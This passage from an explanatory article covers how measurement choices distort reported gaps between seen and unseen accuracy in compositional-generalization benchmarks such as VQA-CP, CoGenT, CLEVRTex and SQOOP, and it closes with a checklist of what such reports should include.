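The copies' accuracies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered images.

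D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. Several of the rules for red cubes and blue spheres, for example, fit the training data perfectly but disagree about blue cubes. Unlike in the conflict that Teney and colleagues describe, a model here can generalize well without giving up any in-distribution accuracy. That model is hard to find, though, because all the candidates score the same on the ordinary test.

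The results of Miller and D'Amour are compatible because they cover different ranges of models. A comparison that includes both weak and strong models can produce a clear linear trend, while models that all score 75.9% can't be ranked by that score. The CLEVRTex results show a smaller version of this effect. On the hard set, the correlation is 0.91 across all 24 models but 0.74 among the ten that scored at least 88% on seen types. So the ordinary test is more useful for ruling out weak models than for choosing between strong ones.

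### How measurement choices change the gap

**Tuning on the unseen test.** The clearest example comes from VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about photographs that tests whether models rely on common answers. Its designers split the questions so that common answers to a type of question in training are rare in the test. For example, "yes" may be the usual answer to "Is there a..." in training, and "no" in the test.

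Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that almost all methods for VQA-CP used the test set to choose models or settings, because the dataset had no official validation set. To show how easy the design was to exploit, they wrote a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions, against 73% for the best published method in their comparison. On yes/no questions from the training distribution, it scored 55%.

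CoGenT has the same weakness. A model that learned to call red objects cubes and grey objects cylinders would get every red or grey cube and cylinder wrong in Condition A and right in Condition B. Repeatedly choosing settings by their score on Condition B could favour models that partly follow such a rule, even if nobody intended it.

The VQA-CP researchers also trained a model with a penalty for giving the correct answer when the question came with the wrong image. Changing the weight of the penalty produced these accuracies:

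| Weight of penalty | Seen distribution | Unseen distribution | Unseen, without yes/no and number questions | Seen, after retraining on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 46.0% | 59.2% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 44.2% | 57.2% |

Researchers choosing by the overall unseen score would pick a weight of 12, but a weight of 5 gave better results on the seen distribution and on the questions that are hardest to guess. The last column shows the effect of another common practice, retraining the model on a different dataset to measure its ordinary accuracy. With a weight of 12, the model lost over ten points on the seen distribution, but the loss appeared to be less than three points when measured after retraining.

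Tuning on the unseen test can be acceptable if the aim is to show that even the most favourable choice leaves a large gap, as in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. This justification doesn't apply to a study that claims a small gap.

If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 runs will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. In the ImageNet experiment, that is 5.4 points on pixelated images but only about 0.2 on the ordinary test, so reporting only the best run exaggerates accuracy on unfamiliar data far more than accuracy on the ordinary test.

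Even an average of a few runs can mislead when most runs fail and a few succeed, as MAC's did on SQOOP. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, all the runs will fail about half the time in a study with three runs, and about 11% of the time in a study with ten.

**Omitting a guessing baseline.** A score of 75% on CLEVR-HOPE's single-object test may sound respectable, but a model can reach it by always answering "no". Baselines also change how large a gap looks. One way to allow for them is to calculate how much of a model's lead over a question-only baseline disappears:

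**share of lead lost = 1 − (unseen accuracy − unseen baseline) ÷ (seen accuracy − seen baseline)**

CoGenT and medium CLEVRTex have similar gaps between seen and unseen accuracy, at 25.2 and 23.1 points. But Tensor-NMN lost 49% of its lead over guessing on CoGenT, while DINOv2 lost 37% on medium CLEVRTex. Guessing scores 50% on SQOOP, so MAC's 13.5-point gap there is 27% of its lead.

**Averaging over unaffected questions.** If new combinations affect only some of the questions, and accuracy on the rest doesn't change, the reported gap is:

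**reported gap = share of questions affected × gap on those questions**

A 40-point loss on a quarter of the questions produces an overall gap of 10 points. Including spheres shrinks CoGenT's gap in this way.

### What to report

A report of a test on unseen combinations should let readers tell a failure to recombine familiar parts from an accident of the test. It should include:

- The held-out combinations, and whether they were missing from the images, the questions and any pretraining data. If objects have more than two properties, the report should also give the share of property pairs that training included.
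- The number of distinct combinations in training as well as the number of images and questions.
- Seen and unseen accuracy for the same trained model, not only the difference between them. Miller and colleagues also recommend plotting both accuracies beside those of other models, which shows whether a new method does better on new data than its ordinary score would predict.
- A question-only baseline for both tests, and the score of any simple rule that could do well.
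- Separate results for the questions that depend on a new combination, and for each attribute type.
- The result of every run, or at least the number of runs and their spread.
- How the researchers chose checkpoints and settings. If they tuned on unseen combinations, those should be different from the ones in the final test.
- The score on the unseen test of a model trained on all the combinations, to show how much of the gap comes from harder questions or more crowded scenes.
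- Results for several sets of held-out combinations and several levels of coverage, since a model that does well on one split may fail on another.
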